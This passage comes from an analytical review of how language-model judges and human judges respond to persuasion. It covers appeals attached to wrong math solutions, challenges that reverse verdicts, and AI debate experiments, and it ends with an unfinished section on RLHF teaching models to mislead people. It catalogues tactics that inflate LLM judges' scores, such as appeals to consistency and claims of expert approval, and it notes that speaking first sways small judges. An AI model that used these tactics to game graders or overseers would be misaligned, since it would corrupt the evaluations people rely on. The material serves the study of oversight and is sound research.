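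Some resistance to persuasion is good reasoning. Suppose two judges hear the same argument, and each thinks it is ten times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A judge who started with 50% confidence in the claim should rise to 91%, while one who started at 1% should reach only 9%. The second judge's strong prior prevents an error if the claim is false but causes one if it is true. A strong prior is therefore an advantage on subjects where training is mostly right, such as basic science. It can also help in a debate with a known answer if the judge already knows which side is correct.

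Zahraei and colleagues found a behavior that is worse than a strong prior, because it affects the rating of the argument itself. A judge that initially gives a conclusion a 1% probability and weighs evidence fairly would reach 91% after three independent arguments of the strength just described. If the judge instead marks down each argument because it disbelieves the conclusion, then treats the low marks as a reason to keep disbelieving, it counts its prior belief twice, and even a long series of good arguments might never change its view.

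In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLM judges factual questions with an answer key and asked whether a response matched the key. In some cases, they replaced the key with a wrong answer. Many judges rejected responses that matched the wrong key when the key conflicted with the answer they would have given.

On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong answer key, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A Qwen model lost 49 points, and a version of it that reasons before answering lost 14. The problem looks much less severe in some newer models and in models that reason at length, but larger models without such reasoning weren't reliably better. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't fix it.

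In one sense, GPT-4o was right to reject false answers, because a person would have had trouble getting a wrong answer past it by slipping one into the key. But facts change after a model's training ends, and a judge that relies on its training over an up-to-date key will mark correct answers wrong. When Lee and colleagues replaced the key with the judge's own mistaken answer, the judge followed it almost perfectly. The judges could therefore do the comparison, and failed mainly when the key conflicted with their own answers. Lee and colleagues did not test people on this task.

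### Debate speeches

Even with these biases, LLM judges can rank opinionated texts much as people do. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 speeches on 76 topics, such as whether to ban anonymous posts. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from older automatic systems, some of which strung together arguments written by people. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how good it was as an opening speech in support of its topic.

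Most of the larger models ranked the speeches similarly to the human average. Qwen-2.5-72B agreed with individual human raters more closely than those raters agreed with one another. But strong judges gave lower scores than people overall, mainly because they scored machine-written speeches lower. Qwen gave the experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

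Prejudice against the topics can't easily explain that gap, because the experts had argued for the same positions. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 raters smoothed out extreme human scores. That would bring the scores of individual speeches closer together, but it wouldn't raise the average for GPT-2's speeches as a group. More likely, people overrated fluent speeches with weak arguments, or the models scored them too harshly. Without an objective measure of a speech's quality, we can't tell which. If people overrated them, fluent wording influenced people more than it influenced the models.

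The models were no longer harsh when they judged newer machine-written speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. They selected five judges whose rankings closely matched those of people, and all five scored the new speeches above the experts' speeches. The judges came from several companies, so a preference for related models doesn't explain all of the results. GPT-4.1's speeches had clear paragraphs and a tidy structure, while the experts' were transcripts of spoken debate. No people rated the new speeches, and judges that match human rankings of older speeches may not match how people would rank the new ones.

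## Appeals and objections addressed to machine judges

Besides arguing about the topic, as in a debate speech, a writer can address the rater directly by pleading for a good mark, mentioning an expert who approved the answer, or objecting to the verdict. Such messages do change LLM judges' verdicts, but most of the experiments had no human raters, so they don't show whether LLM judges are easier to persuade than people. Some also don't show that the judges moved in the direction the message pushed.

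### Seven appeals attached to wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college level. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate mistakes. The researchers then added seven kinds of appeal to the solutions without changing the mathematics, and had 14 LLM judges score each version from 0 to 5.

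Their main results cover four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) on six benchmarks, giving 24 average scores for each appeal. The last two columns of the table come from averaging all the percentage changes they list.

| Appeal | Gist of the message | Scores that rose, out of 24 | Average change, four judges | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You have rated similar solutions highly | 22 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
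| Reciprocity | I took care over this, so please be fair | 23 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | You are a model built to value such logic | 20 | +1.8% | 0% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert checked this | 18 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | Your expertise will let you see the reasoning | 16 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority | 93% of people support this approach | 11 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | This was my best effort with limited resources | 7 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

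Hwang and colleagues report larger averages, such as +1.4% for majority and +0.9% for pity, because they average only the scores that went up. When the decreases are included, both appeals lowered scores on average. GPT-4o's scores fell by about 0.7% across all seven appeals. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, which is true in the sense that each gave higher scores in response to some appeals on some benchmarks.

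The headline figure is an average score inflation of up to 8%. Among the four main judges, the largest change came when appeals to consistency raised the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave on one set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. The typical effect of these appeals was closer to a tenth of a point.

The judges' leniency was a much bigger problem than the appeals. Without any appeal, the four judges gave these wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4. Some of that credit was legitimate, because the prompt also asked about clarity and completeness. But a wrong solution that scores 4.2 without an appeal already has most of the marks. The study set no pass mark, so we can't tell from the scores how many more wrong solutions the judges would have accepted because of an appeal.

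The study also had no control with a neutral added sentence. Any extra sentence might change a score, and if the changes were random, about half the scores would rise. Scores rose in 11 of 24 cases for majority, which is roughly what random changes would produce. Chance probably doesn't explain the results for consistency and reciprocity, which were much more one-sided, but some of the reciprocity messages described the solution as clear and logical, which is close to what the judges were grading.

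Larger models weren't reliably harder to persuade. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the consistency appeal raised scores by an average of 3.7% for the 1B model, 8.5% for 3B, 7.9% for 7B, 2.4% for 14B and 4.0% for 72B. The most extreme result came from LLaMA 3.2 1B, whose average score on the 40 competition problems rose by 53% when the solution included a claim that an expert had approved it. Hwang and colleagues point out that GPT-4o raised its scores more often than the smaller GPT-4o mini, but both models lowered them on average.

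Combining the consistency and identity appeals raised the scores given by Qwen 2.5 14B by about 8% on average, more than three times the effect of the consistency appeal alone. In a separate test, the same judge compared two solutions. Adding the consistency appeal to one of them raised its win rate from 36% to 42%, almost entirely by turning ties into wins.

Warning the judge in the prompt to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened the consistency and pity appeals but not identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the score inflation. However, the test used only one judge and one benchmark, and none of the appeals had changed the average score on that benchmark by more than 1.8% to begin with, so there was little effect for a warning to remove.

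### False citations and claimed majorities

In an earlier test of authority and majority appeals, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues counted changed verdicts instead of higher scores. They used CALM, their automated set of tests for 12 biases in LLM judges. To test appeals to authority, they added an invented citation to one of two answers. To test appeals to the majority, they told the judge that most people preferred one of the answers. They also repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's first verdict.

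| Judge | Plain repetition | Invented citation | Claimed majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 34% | 31% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14% | 15% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 21% | 21% |
| GLM-4 | 12% | 20% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 | 9% | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen2-72B | 10% | 22% | 29% |

The judges sampled their answers with some randomness, so their verdicts could change when they were asked again. The invented citation changed 15% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, but asking again changed 14%, so little of the change can be attributed to the citation. The claimed majority clearly affected every judge, but the measure counts verdicts that moved away from the favored answer the same as those that moved towards it.

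A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer is also good evidence here, if true, because the answers came from collections meant to reflect people's preferences. The same claim about a mathematics solution should carry much less weight, because the judge can check the steps.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures the direction of a label's effect by swapping labels between two answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled "expert" and the second was of unknown origin than when the labels were swapped. The difference was seven points for the label "human". Random changes in its choices would cancel out in this design, so GPT-4o favored the expert label. It had barely responded to an expert's approval in the mathematics test, perhaps because a wrong calculation is easier to check than an open-ended explanation.

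### Objecting after the verdict

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) tested what happens when someone disputes a judge's verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compared 100 pairs of answers from two standard chatbot benchmarks. Repeating the request changed two of the 200 verdicts, and asking the judges to reconsider without suggesting an answer changed none.

They then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. In some challenges they only expressed doubt, in others they said that experts disagreed, and in the rest they gave reasons. Overall, the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts. They reversed 74% when told that experts disagreed, more than when given reasons. Reversals were also more common on the 17 pairs where the two judges had initially disagreed (75%) than on the rest (43%), so close calls seem easier to overturn.

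People had recorded their own preferences for 86 of the pairs. By that standard, 64% of the reversals were harmful, meaning that the judge abandoned the answer people preferred. That sounds as if the challenges worked best against correct verdicts, but the opposite is true. About 68% of the original verdicts matched the human preference. The judges reversed 45% of those and 54% of the others, so the harmful share was

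(0.68 × 0.45) / (0.68 × 0.45 + 0.32 × 0.54) ≈ 0.64.

If the judges had reversed verdicts regardless of whether they were right, 68% of the reversals would have been harmful. The actual share was lower, so the judges were slightly better than chance at choosing which verdicts to reverse. The reversals still did harm overall because most verdicts were right at the start. After the appeal to experts, the judges' agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%, about chance level.

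### An unstable judge and a persuadable one

The judge has only two answers to choose from, so if it changes its verdict, it has to pick the one the challenger wants. We therefore can't tell from the 49% whether a judge accepts the challenger's case or loses confidence whenever anybody objects. To separate these explanations, Dutta and Moharir ran a second version in which the challenge favored an answer chosen independently of the verdict, so about half the time the challenger argued for the answer the judge had already picked.

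Two hypothetical judges illustrate what this can reveal. The unstable judge picks its verdict at random after any challenge. The persuadable judge changes its verdict half the time when the challenger disagrees with it, and never otherwise. The last row gives the real judges' results, inferred from the study's overall figures.

| Judge | Reversals when the challenge opposed the verdict | Reversals when it supported the verdict | Net movement towards the challenger's answer |
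|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Persuadable | 50% | 0% | +25 points |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | about 18% | about 21% | −1.8 points |

The real judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts in this version, but they didn't move towards the challenger's answer any more than they had after the neutral request to reconsider. They seem to have reversed even verdicts that the challenger supported, possibly because a message disputing a verdict suggests it was wrong, whichever answer the message recommends. In a sequence of three challenges, some judges changed their verdict after the appeal to experts and then changed it back after a challenge that gave reasons, which also looks more like instability than persuasion.

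In the first version, the judges gave way to 49% of the challenges that opposed their verdicts, compared with only about 18% in the second, so the 49% rate isn't a fixed property of these judges. The choice of target can't explain the gap, because both figures cover only challenges that opposed the verdict, but differences in wording might.

The remedy depends on the judge's fault. If a judge is unstable, its first verdict may be good, and the simplest protection is to refuse appeals. Refusing appeals doesn't help if a false claim inside the answer can persuade the judge.

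An unstable judge gives an advantage to people who object selectively, even if its reversals don't depend on what they want. They appeal only the verdicts they dislike, so every reversal favors them. Human grading faces similar one-sided pressure. Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, found that male students at a large American public university were 18.6% more likely than female students to receive a favorable grade change. Surveys and an experiment suggested that this was partly because the men were more willing to ask.

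Models can be persuaded to adopt a specific answer as well as to doubt their own, as a test with more than two options shows. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then presented each with a conflicting answer from another model. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and the challenger's was right in the rest. The table shows how often the eight models adopted the challenger's answer on average.

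| How the model met the other answer | Challenger right | Challenger wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments side by side, model as judge | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| Full argument, as a user's reply | 66% | 45% | 21 points |
| Answer only, in formal wording | 32% | 16% | 15 points |
| "Are you sure?" plus the answer | 65% | 43% | 22 points |
| "The answer should be" plus the answer | 93% | 76% | 17 points |

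With the last message, the models adopted the named answer 84.5% of the time. They were therefore following the user, since a model that had only lost confidence could have moved to some other option. GPT-4o mini, one of the judges that showed no net steering in Dutta and Moharir's second version, adopted the named answer 71% of the time. It may have taken the message more as an instruction than as evidence.

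The last column is Youden's index in percentage points, with acceptance of a wrong challenge counted as a false positive. Changing the formal wording to a blunt assertion raised the false positive rate from 16% to 76% but hardly changed the index, so the blunt wording mainly made the models more willing to accept any challenge, right or wrong. The index was highest when the models judged the two arguments side by side. All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini also gave way less often in that setting than when the same argument arrived as a reply; GPT-4o mini gave way more often. Results about chatbots that give way to users, such as the sycophantic answers discussed earlier, therefore probably overstate how easily the same models give way as judges.

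### People who face similar pressure

Hwang and colleagues suggest that human graders may be trained to discount such tactics, but they had no people grade the solutions. Research on teachers is only loosely comparable. In *Beliefs and Influences About Grading Elicited From Student Performance Sketches*, Griswold (1993) asked 326 trainee and experienced teachers to grade students from written sketches that varied in effort. The teachers more often gave lower grades to a hardworking female student with low aptitude and to an able male student who made little effort, so effort didn't simply earn extra marks. But they were reading descriptions of effort, whereas the pity appeal comes from the person who wants the mark.

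Peer review is closer to an appeal, because authors can reply to reviewers, who may then change their ratings. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30% of their ratings after the replies and discussion and lowered 1.5%, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) links the increases to precise replies backed by evidence and finds that vague or defensive replies had little effect. The other reviewers' ratings were among the strongest predictors of whether a reviewer changed a rating.

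The gap between this 30% and the 49% for LLM judges doesn't show that people are harder to persuade. Authors often supply new information, while the appeal to experts supplied none. Reviewers also score on a scale, so they can add a point without changing their recommendation, and nobody assigned good and bad replies to papers at random. The human figure also varies a good deal, as reviewers changed about 10% of scores at one conference in 2016 and 13% at another in 2018.

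Liu, Jecmen and colleagues controlled the objection in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), an experiment in which 108 researchers reviewed an invented paper. Some saw a results figure that had frozen, apparently through a technical fault, and showed almost no improvement. They gave lower scores than a group that saw the working figure. After they were shown the working figure, their revised scores matched the other group's, with no sign that their first impression still influenced them. People can evidently respond well to a sound correction, but the experiment didn't test whether they would resist a baseless one.

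The same paper cites an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing invented scores from other reviewers. This resembles the majority appeal, and the figure is close to the 49% for LLM judges. However, another reviewer's score is reasonable evidence about a paper, and we can't tell from this figure how many reviewers would have changed their scores if they had only been asked to look again.

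A proper comparison would give people and models the same wrong solutions, with an appeal, a neutral sentence or nothing added at random. To test challenges made after the verdict, it would also give both groups a neutral request to reconsider, and choose the target answer independently of their first answer. Some appeals would still not apply equally to people and models. A teacher who reads "you have rated similar solutions highly" can remember whether that is true, but a model that receives each solution in a separate request has no earlier ratings to check. The identity appeal describes the judge as a model built for logic, so it would have to be reworded for people.

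## Debates between a true and a false answer

A judge's choice between two chatbot answers is partly a matter of opinion, so when the judge reverses it, it is often unclear whether the new choice is worse. Questions with a known answer remove that doubt. In a debate, one AI model argues for the true answer, another argues for a false one, and a judge picks between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

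Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. The answer is true in about half the sessions, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. With an even split, Youden's index (here, the share of true answers the judge accepts minus the share of false answers the judge accepts) is twice the accuracy minus 1. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer has an accuracy of 50%, as does one who always rejects it.

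As with any message, measuring how far a debate persuades a judge also requires a verdict from before it.

### Stories the judges had not read

An early experiment found that debate helped both human and model judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants had the full story and could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. The judges saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

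| What the judge had | People | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both human and LLM judges by 28 points. Humans were 12 points more accurate after the debate, the same lead they had when guessing from the question alone.

Human and LLM judges differed more in consultancy. The human judges' accuracy implies that they accepted a consultant's answer 56 percentage points more often when it was true than when it was false. The LLM judge's accuracy implies a difference of only eight points, so it could hardly tell true answers from false ones. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it believed most consultants or few of them.

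Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each and having another model pick the most convincing. The LLM judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, because the true side gained more than the false side, but it fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

These judges could learn a lot from the arguments. The LLM judge's 48% suggests it hadn't memorized the stories, and a verified quotation is strong evidence about what a story says. Debate may help less when the judge already knows the subject or when nobody can verify the debaters' claims.

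### People and models before the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case with 507 people and eight language models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research into them and then gave up.

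Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. It had no source text that the judges lacked, and no software checked its claims. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate and rated their confidence each time.

Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = .068, so the fall may be due to chance). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human judges but not reliably useful for weaker AI judges.

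That conclusion is about how much debate improves accuracy, not how easily a judge is misled. The models started with far more knowledge than the people did. A judge that starts with 85% of its answers right can gain less accuracy from debate, and lose more, than people who start at 41%.

A fairer comparison separates the answers that were right before the debate from those that were wrong. The counts below are derived from the reported percentages. The second row adds two more groups of people, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it.

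| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 41% → 58% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| People, all three groups | 48% → 59% | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
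| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |

Every judge in the table, including Claude, corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it abandoned right ones. Claude's accuracy fell only because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones. If Claude had changed its answers at the rates people did, its accuracy would have fallen from 85% to between 77% and 81%, which is about as far as it actually fell.

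The false side of the debate therefore misled GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and the two Gemini models less often than people, and Claude about as often. That doesn't make these models better at evaluating arguments, because a model that knows the fact has more reason to keep its answer than a person who guessed right. People's average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, compared with 86 or more for the models. The models' correction rates are also rough, because each rests on 14 to 30 verdicts and each model judged most debates twice, with the arguments in a different order.

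The 16-point rise in the main group's accuracy also overstates how much people improved. That group happened to start lower than the others, and accuracy across all three groups rose by 10 points. The main group's final accuracy was 57.6%, which 92 people could have reached by guessing at random. The evidence that debate helped this group is that 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, while only four switched the other way.

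After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a related statement instead of the one debated. These people were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as the main group. Their result isn't clearly above chance, so it doesn't establish that the benefit carries over to related questions.

### One advocate and no opponent

Consultancy shows even more clearly why accuracy is a poor measure of persuasion. Of the 80 people, 34 changed their answers, but accuracy barely changed because about as many switched from right to wrong (18 of 41, or 44%) as from wrong to right (16 of 39, or 41%).

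Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned only 22 of 162 right answers (14%) and corrected seven of 30 wrong ones (23%), but its accuracy fell by eight points, from 84.4% to 76.6%. People were about three times as likely to abandon a right answer, and prior knowledge probably accounts for much of that difference too. Comparing only the accuracies would wrongly suggest that consultants misled Claude and left people unaffected.

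Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving their accuracy, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the main debate group. Claude's confidence fell by about four points after consultancy and one point after debate.

After a debate, people were right somewhat more often when they were confident. Among people who read debates and either stopped there or went on to a discussion, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. A developer who used only the confident verdicts would have a more accurate signal but would have to discard most of the verdicts.

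### Small models and the order of arguments

Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, were all less accurate after debates, but only Gemma's drop, from 72% to 48%, was clearly more than chance. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%.

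The arguments were the same in both orders, so the content of the false argument can't explain these gaps. A debater could easily exploit small models that prefer whichever side they read first by speaking first, without having to argue well. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order.

### Beliefs supplied by a prompt

Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models the same starting point as people. About half the people in the study held a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used prompts to assign general beliefs to the models, half of them true and half false. This lowered the models' initial accuracy to about 50%, which seems to make the comparison much fairer.

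After a debate, judges with a false belief chose the true statement at these rates:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who held a false belief | 20% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |

The people were actually mistaken, whereas the models were assigned a false belief. GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 85% of the time when assigned no belief. The prompt told the models to respond from the assigned perspective, ignore their general knowledge, and change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may seem to conflict. A model that keeps choosing the false statement may have found the argument for it convincing, or may simply be following the instruction to play someone who believes it. The results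 therefore don't show that people are the most open to correction.

The experiment with the invented man Soriel Anvik avoided this problem by training the belief into the model. Nobody has tested models with trained false beliefs alongside people in these debates.

### Votes and discussions

Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident people's verdicts were given more weight, accuracy rose similarly, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

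Part of that 19-point rise comes from majority voting, since the same 216 people improved by 13 points as individuals. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more often. Individual accuracy began slightly below half and ended above it, so voting lowered the starting score and raised the final one.

Voting did little to improve the models' accuracy, but the test left little room for improvement because the researchers decided which belief the majority of each panel held. The panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs. In the three-judge panels, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, a difference that could be chance. After the debate, panels with a true-belief majority were right 95% of the time and panels with a false-belief majority 12% of the time, so the votes mostly reflected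 the assigned beliefs.

In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the mixed panels, each of 105 people chatted with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, one arguing for each statement. The participants didn't know what they were talking to. Nine people corrected a wrong answer and six abandoned a right one, which raised their accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%. The models switched towards the false statement 28 times and towards the true one 12 times. This might mean that people were harder to mislead, but their gain was small and could be due to chance, and the models were again playing assigned roles.

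The effect of discussion on accuracy depended on which models were on the panel. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% when seven copies of Claude discussed the debate, but rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from five different models. In three-judge panels of Claude copies, a judge who alone believed the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone believed the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In the varied panels, those figures were 19% and 26%. Carro and colleagues also gave the varied judges different demographic profiles, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone. When they required three copies of Claude to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

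### A consultant on the wrong side

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

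Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% for people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% for skeptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised the skeptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for cases where the consultant was right and cases where the consultant was wrong, so we can calculate how often people ended up with the consultant's answer.

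| Consultant's answer | Mainstream views | Skeptics | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the person accepted it | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| False, and the person accepted it | 71% | 53% | 63% |
| Difference | 15 points | 29 points | 21 points |

A lone GPT-4o consultant could therefore get people to accept a false claim, or reject a true one, in nearly two-thirds of sessions. Some people already held the wrong answer, but of the 140 sessions in which someone began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 71 ended with the wrong answer. This happened in 61% of such sessions for people with mainstream views and 39% for skeptics.

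Skeptics may be more suspicious of any adviser, which would help them when the adviser is wrong. But each group had only 34 people, who each judged several claims. A regression that allowed for this found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups under consultancy (p = 0.11).

Rahman and colleagues then gave LLM judges the same task. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, almost the same as people's 70.1%. With a consultant instead of a debate, Qwen's accuracy fell 19 points to about 52%. If half its consultants were right, they persuaded Qwen only about three points more often than the wrong ones did, compared with 21 points for people. As with Khan and colleagues' LLM judge, overall accuracy doesn't show how often Qwen accepted true answers or how often it accepted false ones.

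GPT-4o seems to have responded to consultants differently than people did. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on the same claims 67.9% of the time in debates but only 52.2% in consultancy, which is about what chance would produce.

Changing GPT-4o's prompt affected accuracy more than replacing human judges with the model. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy after debates rose to 78.5% if the debaters knew those details and 77.3% if they didn't. They present GPT-4o judges prompted this way as better than people at supervising AI. However, GPT-4o may have already known some of the facts, so its final accuracy doesn't measure how well it resisted the false arguments.

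Rahman and colleagues also tested LLM judges on 184 climate claims to see whether the results held on another subject. No people judged those claims, so the test can't show whether LLMs or people are easier to persuade. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have been about 80% accurate.

### Rhetorical tricks in a detective story

In all these experiments, both sides could use whatever arguments they liked. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, instead gave one side a rhetorical advantage. They had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective mysteries, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The 369 participants each read one debate, without the original story, and chose the side they thought was right.

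Some debates were unaltered. In the others, one side's arguments used one of four techniques:

- Anchoring: returning to a fact from the opening as the standard for judging everything else.
- Fallacies: flawed reasoning, such as pretending there are only two possible explanations.
- Jargon: technical language that makes ordinary evidence sound more rigorous.
- Verbosity: a longer argument with more supporting detail.

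The researchers applied each technique to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, to separate the effect of rhetoric from any preference for the truth. When the side that spoke first used a technique, 66.9% of people chose that side, compared with 49.7% when the other side used one. Half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using the technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

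The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, and only about 75 people saw each one. Not every shift is a mistake, since the verbose version gave readers an additional relevant reason for the accusation as well as more words. By contrast, the people who rejected padded answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment saw pairs meant to differ mainly in length.

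In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a technique. Compared with that baseline, the techniques didn't help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's share by 21 percentage points. Only 72 people read an unaltered debate, so this difference may be due to chance, but it leaves some doubt about which speaker people would have chosen without the techniques.

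Gefei Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories, because the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. The first two may have been easier. Among people who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% in those stories and 51% and 29% in the others. If speaking order did cause the gap, it had a larger effect than the rhetoric, and the gap resembles the order effect in the small models.

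Noticing the techniques might protect people. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, people named a side after giving their verdict, and having just rejected a side may make them more inclined to call it biased. People also reported bias almost as often in unaltered debates (49%) as in altered ones (55%). Those who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, which conflicts with Carro and colleagues' finding that confident verdicts were more reliable.

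### Debates chosen because they moved models

Six language models also judged every debate, which seems to allow a direct comparison between models and people. By a count of the verdicts that Gefei Liu and colleagues published, the techniques changed 97 of the models' 384 verdicts, or about 25%, always in favor of the manipulated side. Compared with the 8.6-point shift in people, that looks like strong evidence that models are easier to sway.

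The researchers used the same verdicts from the six models to choose which altered debates to keep and to measure the shift towards the manipulated side. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model towards that side and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated it again. The debates they kept would therefore show a shift even if the techniques had no effect and the models changed their verdicts at random, so the shift doesn't show that the techniques worked.

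The human result doesn't have this problem, since nobody selected the debates by how people responded. Debates chosen because they swayed models also swayed people, so a trick found by testing models may also work on people who are meant to check AI judges. But the study didn't compare these debates with ones that failed the filter, so it can't show whether the filter favored debates that are more persuasive to people.

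Gefei Liu and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that people and models would differ, but they left that comparison out of their analysis. To test it, they would need both people and models to judge every debate in a set of altered debates selected without using any model's verdicts.

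## Whether training on human preferences makes wrong answers convincing to people

Gefei Liu and colleagues selected debates that swayed models, and those debates also swayed people. Training against a reward model similarly selects for answers that the reward model scores highly, but on a much larger scale. If reward models share some of people's weaknesses, a policy could therefore learn to mislead people who never rated its answers. The main evidence that this happens comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. These models were far weaker than those of 2026.

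### Two tasks and three rewards

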